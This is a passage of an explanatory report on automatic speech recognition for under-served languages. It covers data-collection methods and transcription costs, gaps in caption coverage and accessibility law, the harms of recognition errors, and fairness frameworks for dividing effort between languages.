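| Unnatural speech | 9.1% | Numbers written as digits | 2.0% |
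| Low volume | 5.3% | Inconsistent tags | 1.4% |

Keren and colleagues don't specify which files these percentages refer to. They are probably percentages of the files that had a critical fault, since the transcript figures add up to about 95%. They can hardly be percentages of all files, because half of all transcripts would then belong to a different recording. The number of files with a critical fault is unknown.

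Some of the most common faults are the easiest to fix. A mismatch between a recording and its transcript usually meant somebody had paired the wrong files, and software can trim silence. Inconsistent spelling is also common in the transcripts, but it is harder to fix in a language without a firm spelling standard.

Finally, the team cut the recordings into short clips, ran a recogniser on them and discarded those where its output differed greatly from the transcript. In one discarded clip, the transcript had seven words and the recogniser's output had 37. The collection added 3,350 hours to Omnilingual's training data, a little under ten hours per language. Some languages had fewer than ten speakers, though a few people made up the time by talking for longer.

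### Reading, talking and reusing broadcasts

Other projects have collected more speech per language using different methods. The row for African Next Voices, a network of African universities and organisations, combines its Kenyan, South African and Malian collections.

| Collection | Method | Hours | Hours with transcripts | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilingual ASR Corpus | Answering questions | 3,350 | All | 348 | About 3,500 planned |
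| Common Voice | Volunteers read sentences | 19,000 to 22,100 | All | 134 to over 300 | Not given |
| African Next Voices | Mostly answering questions and describing pictures | About 6,600 | Most | 13 | About 7,500 |
| WAXAL | Describing pictures | Over 14,100 | 2,340 | 19 | At least 5,021 |
| Vaani | Describing pictures | 31,255 | 2,043 | 105 | 158,441 |
| WorldSpeech | Matching existing audio to existing text | 64,970 | All | 76 | Not given |

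Published figures for the size of Common Voice differ, probably because they come from different releases. Diack and colleagues give more than 19,000 hours in 290 languages, while *WorldSpeech* (Asonitis, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) gives 22,100 hours in 134. Keren and colleagues report well over 300 languages, after a Meta-supported fund brought in new communities.

Recording people as they read aloud saves transcription because the text already exists, but the number of hours depends on who volunteers. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Voice has more than 1,183 checked hours of Kinyarwanda. *Swivuriso* (Marivate, Olaleye and colleagues, 2025) reports that one release had nine hours from 28 people for six South African languages combined. Asonitis and colleagues count 134 languages, of which 45 have at least 50 hours.

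Training on read speech caused the same problem in South Africa as in India. Marivate and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Whisper on an older South African collection of read speech and another on their new collection, which mixes read and unscripted speech. The first copy had a word error rate of 14% on the older recordings and 71% on the new ones. The second had 29% on the older recordings and 24% on the new ones.

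Their collection also shows that scripts need checking. In most of the languages they compared, the fine-tuned recogniser made more errors on scripted speech than on unscripted speech. Some of the scripted sentences came from websites and contained English, which the speaker translated into Zulu while reading. The transcript kept the English, so the recogniser's output was scored as wrong when it matched what the speaker said.

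People can describe a picture or answer a question without being able to read, and their speech sounds more like ordinary talk. But somebody then has to transcribe the recordings, and in these projects transcription lags behind collection. About a sixth of the speech that WAXAL's partners collected from 2021 to 2024 has transcripts. In Vaani, which the Indian Institute of Science runs with Google's support, about a fifteenth does.

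Vaani's organisers choose where to record by district rather than by language. They collect about 200 hours in each district, and *VAANI* (2026) gives results for 165 districts. The average speaker talks for only 12 minutes, so the collection includes a very wide range of voices. Project Vaani's website, *Capturing the language landscape for an inclusive digital India*, lists 2,122 transcribed hours. Hugging Face's *HuggingFace, IISc partner to supercharge model building on India's diverse languages* gives the target as 150,000 hours from a million people in all 773 districts, with 15,000 hours transcribed. Vaani has therefore reached about a fifth of its recording target and a seventh of its transcription target.

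Unscripted speech is also harder to collect. In Kenya, checkers rejected 6% to 17% of unscripted recordings and 1.5% to 5% of scripted ones. The recording app failed on older, cheaper phones, and some people were reluctant to give an ID or phone number. Of the 4,677 contributors, 64% had been to college or university and under 3% had only primary schooling. The recordings therefore probably underrepresent the people most likely to need a voice interface.

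Cleaner recordings are easier to transcribe but can leave out features of everyday speech that a recogniser needs. For the Malian part of African Next Voices, Diarra, Coulibaly and colleagues recorded 612 hours of Bambara from 512 people, keeping noise and French to a minimum (*Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP*, 2025). When Bambara speakers judged transcripts of more natural recordings, they slightly preferred those from a model trained on everyday speech to those from a model trained on the new collection, although the second model had the lower word error rate (36.1% against 39.4%).

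Asonitis and colleagues built WorldSpeech without making new recordings, by gathering audio and official transcripts from parliaments, public broadcasters and audiobook archives. They cut the audio into clips of up to 30 seconds and had an existing recogniser transcribe each one. A program then searched the official transcript for the passage closest to that rough output. If the two differed by less than 30% of characters, the team kept the clip and paired it with the official passage.

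This process fails when the recogniser's output is too inaccurate to match to the transcript, which is most likely in the languages that need the data most. The team therefore fine-tuned the recogniser on the clips it had matched and ran the search again. The second pass added 19.5% more hours in Flemish and 201% more in Burmese, and a third pass added little.

Matching existing recordings to their transcripts yields more hours than any of the other methods. WorldSpeech has at least 200 hours of speech in each of 37 languages. Fine-tuning on it cut Whisper's word error rate from 158% to 19% in Khmer, but the rate stayed near 80% in Punjabi. The method works only where somebody has already transcribed speech for another purpose, and most of that speech is formal. Europe and the Americas supply 63% of WorldSpeech's hours, while Africa, South Asia, the Pacific and Central Asia together supply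 12%.

### The price of an hour

Professionals need three to six hours to transcribe an hour of English speech, according to industry figures in *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*. American firms charge $90 to $180 per hour of speech, or about $30 per hour of work.

The same study followed ten Bambara transcribers in Mali for a month. They only had to correct a recogniser's draft, yet each hour of speech took them 36 hours. They worked at home, with power cuts and bad internet connections. Three of them spent a day under observation in an office and still needed about 30 hours per hour of speech. All nine who answered a survey had degrees, but six had been studying written Bambara for less than three years, because Malian schools teach in French.

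A better draft saves much of this labour. Diarra and colleagues retrained the recogniser on 98 hours of corrected transcripts, which cut its WER on their test recordings from 43% to 29%. Correcting its drafts then took about 17 hours per hour of speech. The first hundred hours in a language therefore take the most labour per hour to transcribe, and they reduce the labour needed for later hours.

When a language has no established spelling, linguists write down its sounds instead, which takes 30 to 120 hours for each hour of speech.

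Wanzare and colleagues give the fullest list of pay rates. In Kenya, speakers received $16 per hour of accepted recordings, transcribers $38 per hour and reviewers $27 per hour of review. It is unclear whether the $38 was for an hour of speech or an hour of work, but an hour of speech seems far more likely, since $38 for an hour of work would be more than American customers pay for English transcription. If so, and if Kenyan languages take as long to transcribe as Bambara, transcribers would earn only about $1 to $2 per hour of work. Kenyan languages may well be quicker to transcribe, since Kikuyu has a stronger written tradition.

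Scripted recordings also cost money to prepare. The Kenyan team needed 800 to 1,000 sentences for each hour of accepted speech and paid about 8 cents for each sentence that someone translated or wrote. If each sentence is read only once, the text costs $60 to $80 per hour of speech, several times what the reader earns.

### From 50 hours to 1,000 languages

In Kinyarwanda, 50 hours of training speech was enough to produce a draft transcript that a person could correct, and 200 hours brought smaller but useful gains. Marivate and colleagues found a similar pattern in seven South African languages, where the average word error rate was 27% with 50 hours, 20% with 150 and 18% with 250.

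The estimates below assume unscripted speech, one hour per speaker, one paid hour of review for each hour of speech, and Kenyan pay for speakers and reviewers. They also assume that transcription takes as long as it did for Bambara, which was 36 hours of work for each of the first 100 hours of speech and 17 for each hour after that. The $38 rate is ambiguous, so the table gives both readings and an assumed wage of $5 an hour, which falls between them.

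| Goal | Speakers | Hours of transcription work | Total pay at $38 per hour of speech | Total pay at $5 per hour of work | Total pay at $38 per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language, 50 hours | 50 | 1,800 | $4,050 | $11,150 | $70,550 |
| One language, 200 hours | 200 | 5,300 | $16,200 | $35,100 | $210,000 |
| 1,000 languages, 50 hours each | 50,000 | 1.8 million | $4.1 million | $11.2 million | $71 million |
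| 1,000 languages, 200 hours each | 200,000 | 5.3 million | $16.2 million | $35.1 million | $210 million |

One transcriber working full-time would take about a year to bring a language to 50 hours and about three years to bring it to 200. The $5 column is probably the most realistic for a project that pays people for their time.

These figures include only pay for speaking, transcribing and reviewing, not managers, software, travel, recruitment or rejected recordings. They also count every recorded hour as an hour of speech, but removing silence from the 612 hours of Bambara left 423. If pay is half the full cost, which is a guess, recording and transcribing 200 hours in each of 1,000 languages would cost about $70 million at a wage of $5 an hour.

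Finding people may be harder than finding money. Vaani has already recorded 158,441 people, so recruiting 200,000 speakers seems plausible, although a language with a few dozen elderly speakers could never supply 200. Transcribers are scarcer than speakers. Even for Bambara, which has more than 15 million speakers, most of the transcribers were fairly new to writing the language. *Cost Analysis* cites an estimate that roughly 3,000 languages have an established writing system, but almost nobody writes in most of the African ones. The cost per language would therefore probably rise well before a programme reached its thousandth language.

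### The coalition of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, 60 organisations jointly committed to closing the language gap in AI, including the shortage of speech data. They include Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation, the World Bank, UNICEF and Senegal's digital ministry, along with groups that already collect speech, such as Digital Umuganda in Rwanda. Meta is not listed as a signatory. The organisations aim to enable an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are under-represented in today's models to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026).

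The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* commits its signatories to work on openly licensed language data, benchmarks that measure progress towards the goal, and models and applications that any developer can use. They also promise to protect privacy, consent and data sovereignty. They say they will come together to speed up this work within a year and report on progress as they reach milestones.

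The text contains no funding amounts, named languages or error rate at which a tool would count as usable. A weak standard would make it much easier to claim the goal had been met, since OpenAI already lists Yoruba as a language Whisper supports. The goal is also measured in people, so the coalition could meet most of it with the larger under-served languages and leave thousands of small ones as they are.

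Some signatories evidently have the money to fund recordings. ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026) reports that the foundation had committed $1 billion the week before to AI projects in health, education and farming. That is nearly five times the highest estimate in the table, though it is unclear how much, if any, will pay for transcribed speech.

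At the launch, the signatories gave themselves a year to settle the coalition's structure, its governance and who would do what. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, said that a secretariat would track each signatory's commitments and that the foundation might nudge partners to fill larger gaps. In a statement on joining, the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI, 2026) pressed the other signatories, calling on developers to test their systems on low-resource languages and on funders to treat this work as core infrastructure. The wider coalition does not appear to have published a progress report by early December 2026.

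## What do people lose when captions and dictation leave out their language?

Omnilingual ASR supports more than 1,600 languages, but the automatic captions in ordinary phones, video sites and meeting software cover fewer than 80. This table counts the languages on each company's own list. It counts regional varieties such as British and Indian English as one language, but Cantonese as separate from Mandarin wherever a list names it.

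| Service | Languages it captions | Some large languages missing |
|---|---|---|
| Google Meet | 78 (56 in beta) | Punjabi, Hausa, Yoruba |
| YouTube, uploaded videos | 67 | Urdu, Hausa, Yoruba |
| Microsoft Teams | 44 | Bengali, Urdu, Swahili |
| Zoom (March 2025) | 33 | Bengali, Urdu, Swahili |
| Android Live Caption | 14 | Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian |
| iPhone Live Captions (iOS 26) | 8 | Hindi, Arabic, Portuguese |
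| YouTube, live streams | 1 | All except English |

Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo, Fulani and Nigerian Pidgin each have tens of millions of speakers and appear on none of these lists.

Google's list for Meet is the longest and includes ten of South Africa's eleven official spoken languages, but Google marks every language from sub-Saharan Africa as beta. YouTube's *Use automatic captioning* includes Basque and Javanese but not Catalan or Welsh. Microsoft's list for Teams includes Welsh, Catalan and Maltese, but Hindi is its only South Asian language and it has none from sub-Saharan Africa. The Zoom figure comes from Zoom's *Enabling and configuring translated captions* as of March 2025. Four months later, Zoom (2025) advertised translated captions in over 36 languages, which may count regional varieties separately.

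Phones have the shortest language lists, probably because the software has to run on the phone itself. Google's *Live Caption* lists 14 languages for recent phones, seven for the older Pixel 4 and 5, and only English for the Pixel 2 and 3. Live Transcribe, an Android app that relies on Google's servers, supported over 70 languages when it launched, according to Google Research's *Real-time Continuous Transcription with Live Transcribe* (2019).

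The iPhone supports far more languages for blind users than for deaf users. Apple's *iOS and iPadOS 26 Feature Availability* lists the screen reader for blind people in more than 40 languages and Live Captions in eight. A blind speaker of Marathi or Basque can have the screen read aloud, but a deaf speaker of either language gets no Live Captions. The technical reason is that a screen reader needs only one clear voice, while a speech recogniser has to handle everyone's.

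Newer Apple products have not added many languages. Apple's *watchOS 27 Feature Availability* lists the same eight languages for captions on the Apple Watch. In 2026 Apple also announced automatic captions for people's own videos, which would start in English, and only in the United States and Canada, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says iOS 27 Can Automatically Add Captions to Your Personal iPhone* (2026).

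### What live captions need beyond a transcript

Live captions have to appear while the person is still talking, so the recogniser can't use the end of a sentence to work out its beginning. When a live stream ends, YouTube throws away its captions and makes new ones from the recording, and the new captions may differ.

Speed is a particular problem for the models that do best in under-served languages. On a single processor thread, the fine-tuned Omnilingual model in *WaxalNet* can't keep up with a speaker, and the faster CTC version gets more words wrong.

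Conversations also involve several people, who interrupt each other and switch languages. Google warns that Live Caption is not meant for calls with more than one other person, and YouTube lists overlapping speakers and mixed languages as reasons a video may have no captions. Zoom's captions can follow a speaker who switches languages, but only between languages that Zoom supports. Someone who mixes Yoruba and English would get captions for the English parts at best.

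Captions also need to get names right and convey sounds other than words. Teams may use participants' names, the meeting invitation and recent emails to improve its captions. Android and YouTube can show laughter, gasps or a raised voice, but only in English. Researchers at the University of Washington who worked with Zoom on its captions also emphasize the captions' position and size, and language switching.

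Counting the languages on Zoom's March 2025 list also hides a gap. Zoom could translate captions into Bengali, Greek, Norwegian and Welsh, but it could not recognise speech in those languages. A Welsh speaker could therefore read an English colleague's words in Welsh, but a deaf colleague got no captions when the Welsh speaker replied in Welsh.

### What the law requires

US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require television distributors to caption all new English and Spanish programmes unless an exemption applies. The FCC, which enforces the rule, recognises twelve categories of automatic exemption. One covers programmes in other languages, except scripted ones that a newsroom system can turn into captions. An unscripted talk show in Vietnamese or Navajo can therefore legally air without captions.

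The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) applies more broadly, covering employers and businesses open to the public as well as public bodies. Its most detailed requirements for websites and apps come from a 2024 rule that applies only to state and local governments. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved the deadline for governments serving 50,000 or more people from April 2026 to April 2027. Smaller governments have until April 2028, according to CTAS's *DOJ Extends WCAG 2.1 AA Compliance Deadlines for Local Governments*, a notice for officials in Tennessee.

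The technical standard behind the rule, WCAG 2.1, calls for captions on recorded and live video, with no exception by language. A county that posts a vaccination video in Hmong would therefore generally have to caption it. But the caption requirement doesn't oblige the county to make the video, so the rule could discourage some officials from publishing in languages that are expensive to caption.

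Automatic captions may not satisfy the ADA even where they exist. NEOMED's *Automated Captions in Zoom*, guidance from a medical university in Ohio, warns that such captions do not automatically qualify as an accommodation and directs people who need one to the staff who arrange it. In English, that often means booking a human captioner, but most under-served languages have hardly any trained captioners.

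The European Accessibility Act, which has applied since June 2025, covers products and services such as smartphones, banking and online shops. It requires television and streaming providers to pass on subtitles intact and in time with the sound, but it doesn't require anyone to write them. A separate EU directive calls for broadcasters to make their programmes progressively more accessible. In Britain, the regulator Ofcom requires most larger channels to subtitle 80% of their programmes but exempts channels with very small audiences, which probably include many minority-language channels.

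These laws regulate broadcasters, public bodies, employers and sellers. None of them lists languages that a company such as Apple or Zoom must support in its captions.

### Deaf and hard-of-hearing people

Automatic captions are most clearly useful in unplanned conversations, such as a chat in a corridor or a question at a pharmacy counter, where nobody can book a captioner. Google Research said it built Live Transcribe because human captioners can be prohibitively expensive and people often have to book them far in advance.

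This is a strong argument, but Google Research and Zoom support it only with reasoning and users' comments. Neither reports how much more of a conversation people follow with captions, and their evidence is not about under-served languages. There is no obvious reason why a deaf speaker of Hausa would benefit less than a deaf speaker of English from captions of the same quality, but captions of that quality are hard to get in Hausa.

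Captions help only people who can read them. Malian schools teach in French, so many deaf Malians who went to school may find French easier to read than Bambara. For them, the most useful service might be French captions of Bambara speech. These would still require a Bambara recogniser or a model that translates the speech directly, and either would need training on Bambara recordings.

### People who cannot read or type

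For someone who can't read, speech may be the only practical way to use a phone for anything beyond calls. *Voice Isn't Failing LMICs* (2026), a guest article on ICTworks from the non-profit CLEAR Global, cites figures from Mozambique's Ministry of State Administration showing that in parts of the country, 81% of women can't read and write and only 20% understand Portuguese, the official language. Most of them can't use a menu in Portuguese, whether it is written or spoken.

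The article responds to an earlier complaint on the same site that voice-only services were failing small businesses in poorer countries. CLEAR Global blames the data, saying that young men with urban accents often dominate voice collections, and that models for Portuguese are usually built for Portugal or Brazil and fail users in Angola or Mozambique. Banga and colleagues similarly found in India that the kind of speech in the training data made a large difference. But the article reports no trial in which better data made a voice service succeed, and CLEAR Global has an interest in this explanation because it works on language data. A service could also fail because it is slow, uses too much airtime or gives poor advice.

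People who can read but can't use their hands are in a similar position. Voice Control, which lets them operate an iPhone by speaking, supports 12 languages in iOS 26, but not Hindi.

### Patients, farmers and pupils

Funders mostly justify their spending by pointing to health, farming and education. At the September coalition's launch, Elizabeth Kelly, Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, said the company could not achieve the benefits it wanted for patients and students "unless we actually get this language piece right", ABC News reported. She also acknowledged that the company's products lag in many African languages.

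Speech recognition that works in a farmer's language very plausibly has to come before any benefit from a voice advice service, because a farmer can't use advice from a service that doesn't recognize the question. But a low error rate doesn't show how much the farmer's harvest improves once the service works. Muchai and colleagues' work on Kikuyu farming speech, for example, produced better transcripts, which is not evidence of better crops.

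In *Automatic Speech Recognition for the Basaà Language*, Ngo Mock, Varmantchaonala and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about a Cameroonian language with about 300,000 speakers. They say people without speech recognition in their language are effectively excluded from voice assistants, health applications and educational platforms. Cameroon's only official languages are French and English, and the team knew of no earlier recogniser for Basaà. Theirs had a word error rate of 14.1%, and they built it into a prototype phone app, Mahop, that transcribes speech and collects new recordings.

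The low error rate is for recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. The collection has 13 hours of checked recordings from 52 people, and the team divided it by clip rather than by speaker, so the same voices probably occur in both training and testing. The results show that a recogniser for Basaà is feasible, but the paper does not measure whether anyone in Cameroon gets better care or schooling from one.

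### Linguists and communities with untranscribed recordings

Transcription is the only use here for which time savings have been measured. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages* (Taguchi, Takubo and Chiang, 2026) covers Ikema, which about 1,300 people, most of them over 60, speak on the Miyako Islands in southern Japan. The team built a 6.3-hour transcribed corpus from dictionary entries, audiobooks and recordings from nearly twenty years of fieldwork. Much of the corpus is one man's voice.

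Researchers fine-tuned a recogniser to write Ikema in kana, the Japanese syllable script. It had a character error rate of 20.9% and a word error rate of 62.6%. They then asked two people to transcribe a new five-minute recording. Each typed one half from scratch and corrected the recogniser's draft of the other half, with the halves swapped for the second person.

| Transcriber | Hours of work per hour of speech, from scratch | With a draft |
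|---|---|---|
| Expert with 19 years' experience of Ikema | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| Learner with less than a year's | 17.2 | 13.6 |

(The hours allow for the slightly different lengths of the two halves. By the team's own calculation, which doesn't, the transcribers worked 19% and 23% faster.)

The trial was tiny, with two people and under four minutes of speech, but its design rules out some other explanations. If one half of the recording had been easier, the draft should have seemed to help one person and hinder the other. Practice can't explain the learner's gain either, because the learner had the draft first. Both also found the work somewhat easier with a draft. The recogniser often got a common filler and a fixed expression right, which saved typing and listening again.

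The drafts were surprisingly bad, differing from the two people's transcripts by 25% to 30% of characters. Diallo and colleagues expected that correcting Bambara text with a word error rate of 47% might take longer than typing it, and the Ikema drafts were probably worse. One difference is that Ikema has no official spelling. Even the two people disagreed on 17% of characters, so many of the recogniser's "errors" were acceptable ways to write what the speaker said. The team found that the draft often stayed close to the actual pronunciation, which is what a linguist wants.

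Better drafts probably save more, as the retrained Bambara recogniser did in Mali, though the transcribers there had also gained experience by then.

Taguchi and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which members of some speaker communities preferred to transcribe without a recogniser. Some Ikema speakers find the kana spelling hard to read, and the team acknowledges that a recogniser may favour one way of writing over others that people use. Faster transcription leaves a fuller record of Ikema, but it is much harder to show that it helps anyone go on speaking the language.

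### How an error becomes a harm

Mistakes in doses and names are among the most likely to hurt someone. Suppose a health worker dictates a note in which four words matter: the drug, the dose, the number of times a day and the number of days. If errors were equally likely on every word, the most accurate recognisers in AfriVox-v2 would get at least one of the four wrong in about 25% of notes in Swahili, 72% in Yoruba and 82% in Fulani (1 − 0.93⁴, 1 − 0.73⁴ and 1 − 0.65⁴).

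Real errors cluster in the hardest recordings, so the true shares are probably lower, and numbers or drug names may be harder or easier to recognize than the average word. Still, a WER of 7%, which looks good on a benchmark, could leave a mistake in a large minority of such notes. A wrong number looks as plausible on the page as the right one, and if nobody checks it, the patient could get the wrong dose. A misheard name could put the note in another patient's file.

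People can also be harmed when speech recognition works perfectly but the translation is wrong. The Gates Foundation has warned, in a hypothetical example, that if a pregnant woman in Malawi said that her water had broken, a model with unrepresentative language data could translate this as her having "thrown away water". A service that took the phrase literally might respond to a woman in labour as if she had a household problem.

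Errors can also hurt the speaker. By default, YouTube replaces potentially inappropriate words in automatic captions with a blank, partly because the recogniser can produce such words when nobody said them.

### No service, or a bad one

People whose language is missing from the list of supported languages at least know it's missing. They can bring a relative to the clinic, pay an interpreter or struggle along in the official language. But the relative then learns about the illness, an interpreter may not be available, and some people don't speak the official language at all. The harm of having no service is mostly that people have to depend on others or go without.

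A bad service can hide its mistakes from the people who rely on it. When Whisper transcribed a Khasi reading as "thank you for watching" in Malay, anyone who knew the recording could see the mistake, but a deaf viewer would have seen a fluent sentence. Teams detects when people are speaking a language other than the one in the meeting's settings and prompts somebody to change it, but Yoruba isn't one of the options.

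A bad service can also displace a better one. A hospital that believes its software supports a language has less reason to pay for an interpreter, even if the software gets a third of the words wrong. No source here measures how often this happens, though NEOMED's warning about automatic captions suggests at least one institution takes the risk seriously.

How much accuracy a service needs therefore depends heavily on whether its users can catch the mistakes. The Ikema transcribers could hear the recording and correct the draft, so a recogniser that got most words wrong still saved them time. A deaf viewer can't compare the captions with the sound, and a farmer who can't read can't check what a dictation app has written. The app can partly solve the farmer's problem by reading the number back and asking for a yes or no, but the deaf viewer may have no remedy except asking someone who heard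 what was said.

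## How should effort be divided fairly between languages?

It is fairly easy to argue that under-served languages should get more effort than they do now, but much harder to say which should come first. A funder might have to choose between Fulani, with 37 million speakers, and Ikema, with 1,300.

### The equity argument

The general argument runs roughly like this:

1. Speech recognition gives people something valuable, such as captions, dictation or a phone service they can use without reading.
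2. Speakers of a few dozen languages get most of this benefit, while speakers of thousands of others get little or none.
3. The difference does not come from what speakers need or have chosen.
4. Those who decide who gets a valuable benefit should not leave people out for reasons unrelated to need or choice, if they could include them at a reasonable cost.
5. Many more languages could be included at a reasonable cost.
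6. So funders and developers should put a larger share of their effort into under-served languages.

The evidence for the second premise is strong. The third is also hard to deny, because nobody chooses their first language and research effort follows a language community's income as well as its size. The fifth is plausible for languages with many speakers who can write, but less plausible for the others.

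The fourth premise is a moral claim, and most of the argument depends on it. It is easier to accept when applied to a government, which owes its citizens equal treatment, than to a company that sells captions. People can accept it for different reasons, which lead to different ways of dividing the money.

### What fairness could mean

One reason to fund speech recognition is that it benefits people, and those benefits matter equally whoever receives them. A funder who thinks this way should choose the project with the largest total benefit, which usually favours languages with many speakers. Another reason is that each language has equal standing as the inheritance of a community. On this view, a good recogniser for Ikema is worth as much as one for Telugu.

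A third view gives priority to the worst off, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) describes ways to train models that combine this aim with maximizing total benefit. The two aims often conflict, so designers have to decide how much total benefit to give up to help the worst off. In speech recognition, it also matters whether "the worst off" means languages or people. Speakers of the worst-served language may all be comfortable in a well-served one, while a deaf person who knows only Hausa has no such alternative.

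Equal error across languages is a poor guide to spending. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) defines linguistic fairness as zero variance between languages in a model's error, so a model that performs equally badly in every language counts as fair.

A guaranteed minimum seems to suit speech recognition better. On this view, every language should reach a usable standard before anyone pays to improve those already above it. The standard is hard to choose, and the coalition formed in September 2026 has not chosen one.

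Finally, some people treat language as a matter of rights, which a larger benefit to somebody else doesn't override.

### A formula with one adjustable number

Blasi and colleagues turned the first two views into a single formula. They start with a language's utility, which is the technology's performance in that language divided by the best possible performance, so it runs from 0 to 1. For speech recognition, a simple version would be 1 minus the word error rate, with anything below zero counted as zero. Each language also gets a demand weight, based on its number of speakers:

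demand weight = (speakers of the language)^t / sum of (speakers)^t over all languages

global utility = sum over all languages of (demand weight × utility)

The number t (τ in the original) ranges from 0 to 1. At t = 1 a language's weight is proportional to its number of speakers, so every speaker counts equally. Lower values are a compromise between this and t = 0, where every language has the same weight.

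Blasi and colleagues used the formula to find which languages offered the largest gains in five language technologies, none of them speech recognition. With t near 1, the priorities were Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish. With balanced settings, they were languages such as Amharic, Bambara, Bengali and Yoruba, and with t near 0, they were small languages such as Warlpiri, in Australia, and North Sami.

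Keren and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of global utility for speech recognition at t = 0. If a language's utility is 1 minus its character error rate, the languages in Omnilingual ASR total about 1,500 out of a possible 7,000, or about 0.2. This estimate is generous because many of the test recordings are scripture readings. Most of the shortfall comes from languages with no score. Massoud and Ahmadi found that nearly three-quarters of the 8,168 languages in their index have no meaningful presence in language technology.

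### One budget, three languages

Suppose a funder has enough money for one project. Language A has 90 million speakers and a utility of 0.95, which the money would raise by 0.03. Language B has 9 million speakers and a utility of 0.70, which would rise by 0.15. Language C has 1 million speakers and a utility of 0.40, which would rise by 0.40.

At t = 0.5 the weights depend on the square roots of the speaker numbers. In millions, these are 9.49, 3 and 1, which add up to 13.49. B's weight is therefore 3 / 13.49, or 0.222, and improving B raises global utility by 0.222 × 0.15, or 0.033. The other gains work the same way:

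| Project | Gain in global utility at t = 1 | At t = 0.5 | At t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve A | **0.027** | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Improve B | 0.014 | **0.033** | 0.050 |
| Improve C | 0.004 | 0.030 | **0.133** |

C wins from t = 0 to about t = 0.45, B from there to about t = 0.70, and A from there to t = 1.

The formula does not determine the right value of t. Song, Cui and colleagues (2023) chose 0.4 for *GlobalBench*, a public leaderboard for language technology, to balance people against languages. At 0.4 the funder would choose C, but at 0.5 it would choose B, and it is hard to think of a principled reason to prefer either value.

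### Measuring inequality with the Gini coefficient

Global utility can rise while the gap between languages widens, as it would if the funder chose A. Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, therefore applied the Gini coefficient to performance, with 0 again meaning perfect equality. Song and colleagues give the formula. With n languages ranked from the worst performance (y₁) to the best (yₙ):

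G = (1/n) × [n + 1 − 2 × (n·y₁ + (n−1)·y₂ + … + 1·yₙ) / (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ)]

For the three languages, G starts at 0.179. Improving language A raises it to 0.186, while improving B lowers it to 0.167 and improving C lowers it to 0.068.

This measure has no weights for speakers, so it treats languages equally, just as t = 0 does. This affects the method Khanuja and colleagues propose for spending a fixed budget on labelled data. At each step, they give the next labelled item to the language where the rise in global utility plus the fall in G would be largest. They set t = 1 because they want to benefit all speakers. In the three-language example, though, the combined score is 0.020 for A, 0.026 for B and 0.115 for C. C, the smallest language, scores by far the highest because, with only three languages, the change in G is much larger than the change in global utility.

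The Gini coefficient can also improve when nobody benefits. If A's utility fell from 0.95 to 0.70 and nothing else changed, G would drop to 0.111, a better score than improving B would give. If all three utilities halved, G would stay the same.

G also depends heavily on which languages are counted. GlobalBench reports a G of 0.992 for software that finds names in text, calculated over 6,671 languages, of which only 60 had any results. Even if the software worked equally well in all 60, G would be 0.991, so the figure almost entirely measures coverage. G is useful as a warning that the gap between languages may be widening while the average rises, but it is a poor target for spending.

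### Language rights

A right is different from a factor to be weighed against others. If a defendant has a right to understand her trial, the court can't deny it because the money would help more people elsewhere.

The strongest international text for small communities is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted by the General Assembly in 2007 (reprinted by the Department of Justice Canada, 2020). Article 13 gives Indigenous peoples the right to use, develop and pass on their languages. The same article asks states to make sure that language is no barrier for them, in either direction, when they take part in politics, go to court or deal with officials, if necessary "through the provision of interpretation or by other appropriate means". Article 16 covers media in their own languages, and none of these rights depends on the number of speakers.

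Speech recognition could plausibly be one of the "other appropriate means", for example by captioning a public hearing. But a human interpreter would also meet the duty, and a recogniser that gets a third of the words wrong would be inadequate. The declaration is also not a binding treaty, and is described in its own text as a standard of achievement.

The European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages is binding on the 25 states that have ratified it. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages* (1992) explains that the Charter's main purpose is cultural. It protects languages rather than their speakers, and creates no individual or collective rights. It covers languages with a long history in a country, but not dialects or the languages of recent migrants. In the Netherlands, it therefore supports Frisian but not Tigrinya,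 even though Tigrinya speakers may need captions more.

The Charter also sets no minimum number of speakers, and states judge how many justify each measure. In the Council of Europe's *Application of the European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages* (2025), the Charter's experts encourage states to provide public services in these languages wherever enough speakers traditionally live, "irrespective of thresholds".

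Birnie (2025) argues in *No language left behind* that the European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages predates the rise of the internet, and that existing law leaves a gap on minority languages in AI. The Charter's experts have tried to fill that gap through interpretation. The Council of Europe's *Statement on the promotion of regional or minority languages through artificial intelligence* (2022) encourages states to include these languages in AI research and to plan applications together with their users, but it can't oblige them to. Neither the Charter nor the Statement mentions speech recognition.

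The most direct claim is Article 40 of the *Universal Declaration of Linguistic Rights*, which entitles all language communities to information technology products in their own language. The writers' association PEN and other non-governmental groups signed the declaration in Barcelona in 1996, but UNESCO never formally approved it, so it has moral force at most.

### Van Parijs on linguistic justice

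In *Linguistic justice for Europe and for the World*, the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs (2011) sets out the fullest theory of what speakers of different languages owe each other. He welcomes the spread of English as a shared language because it lets people in different countries communicate and organise cheaply. He also thinks it creates three injustices. He was writing about people learning languages, but each injustice has a counterpart in speech recognition.

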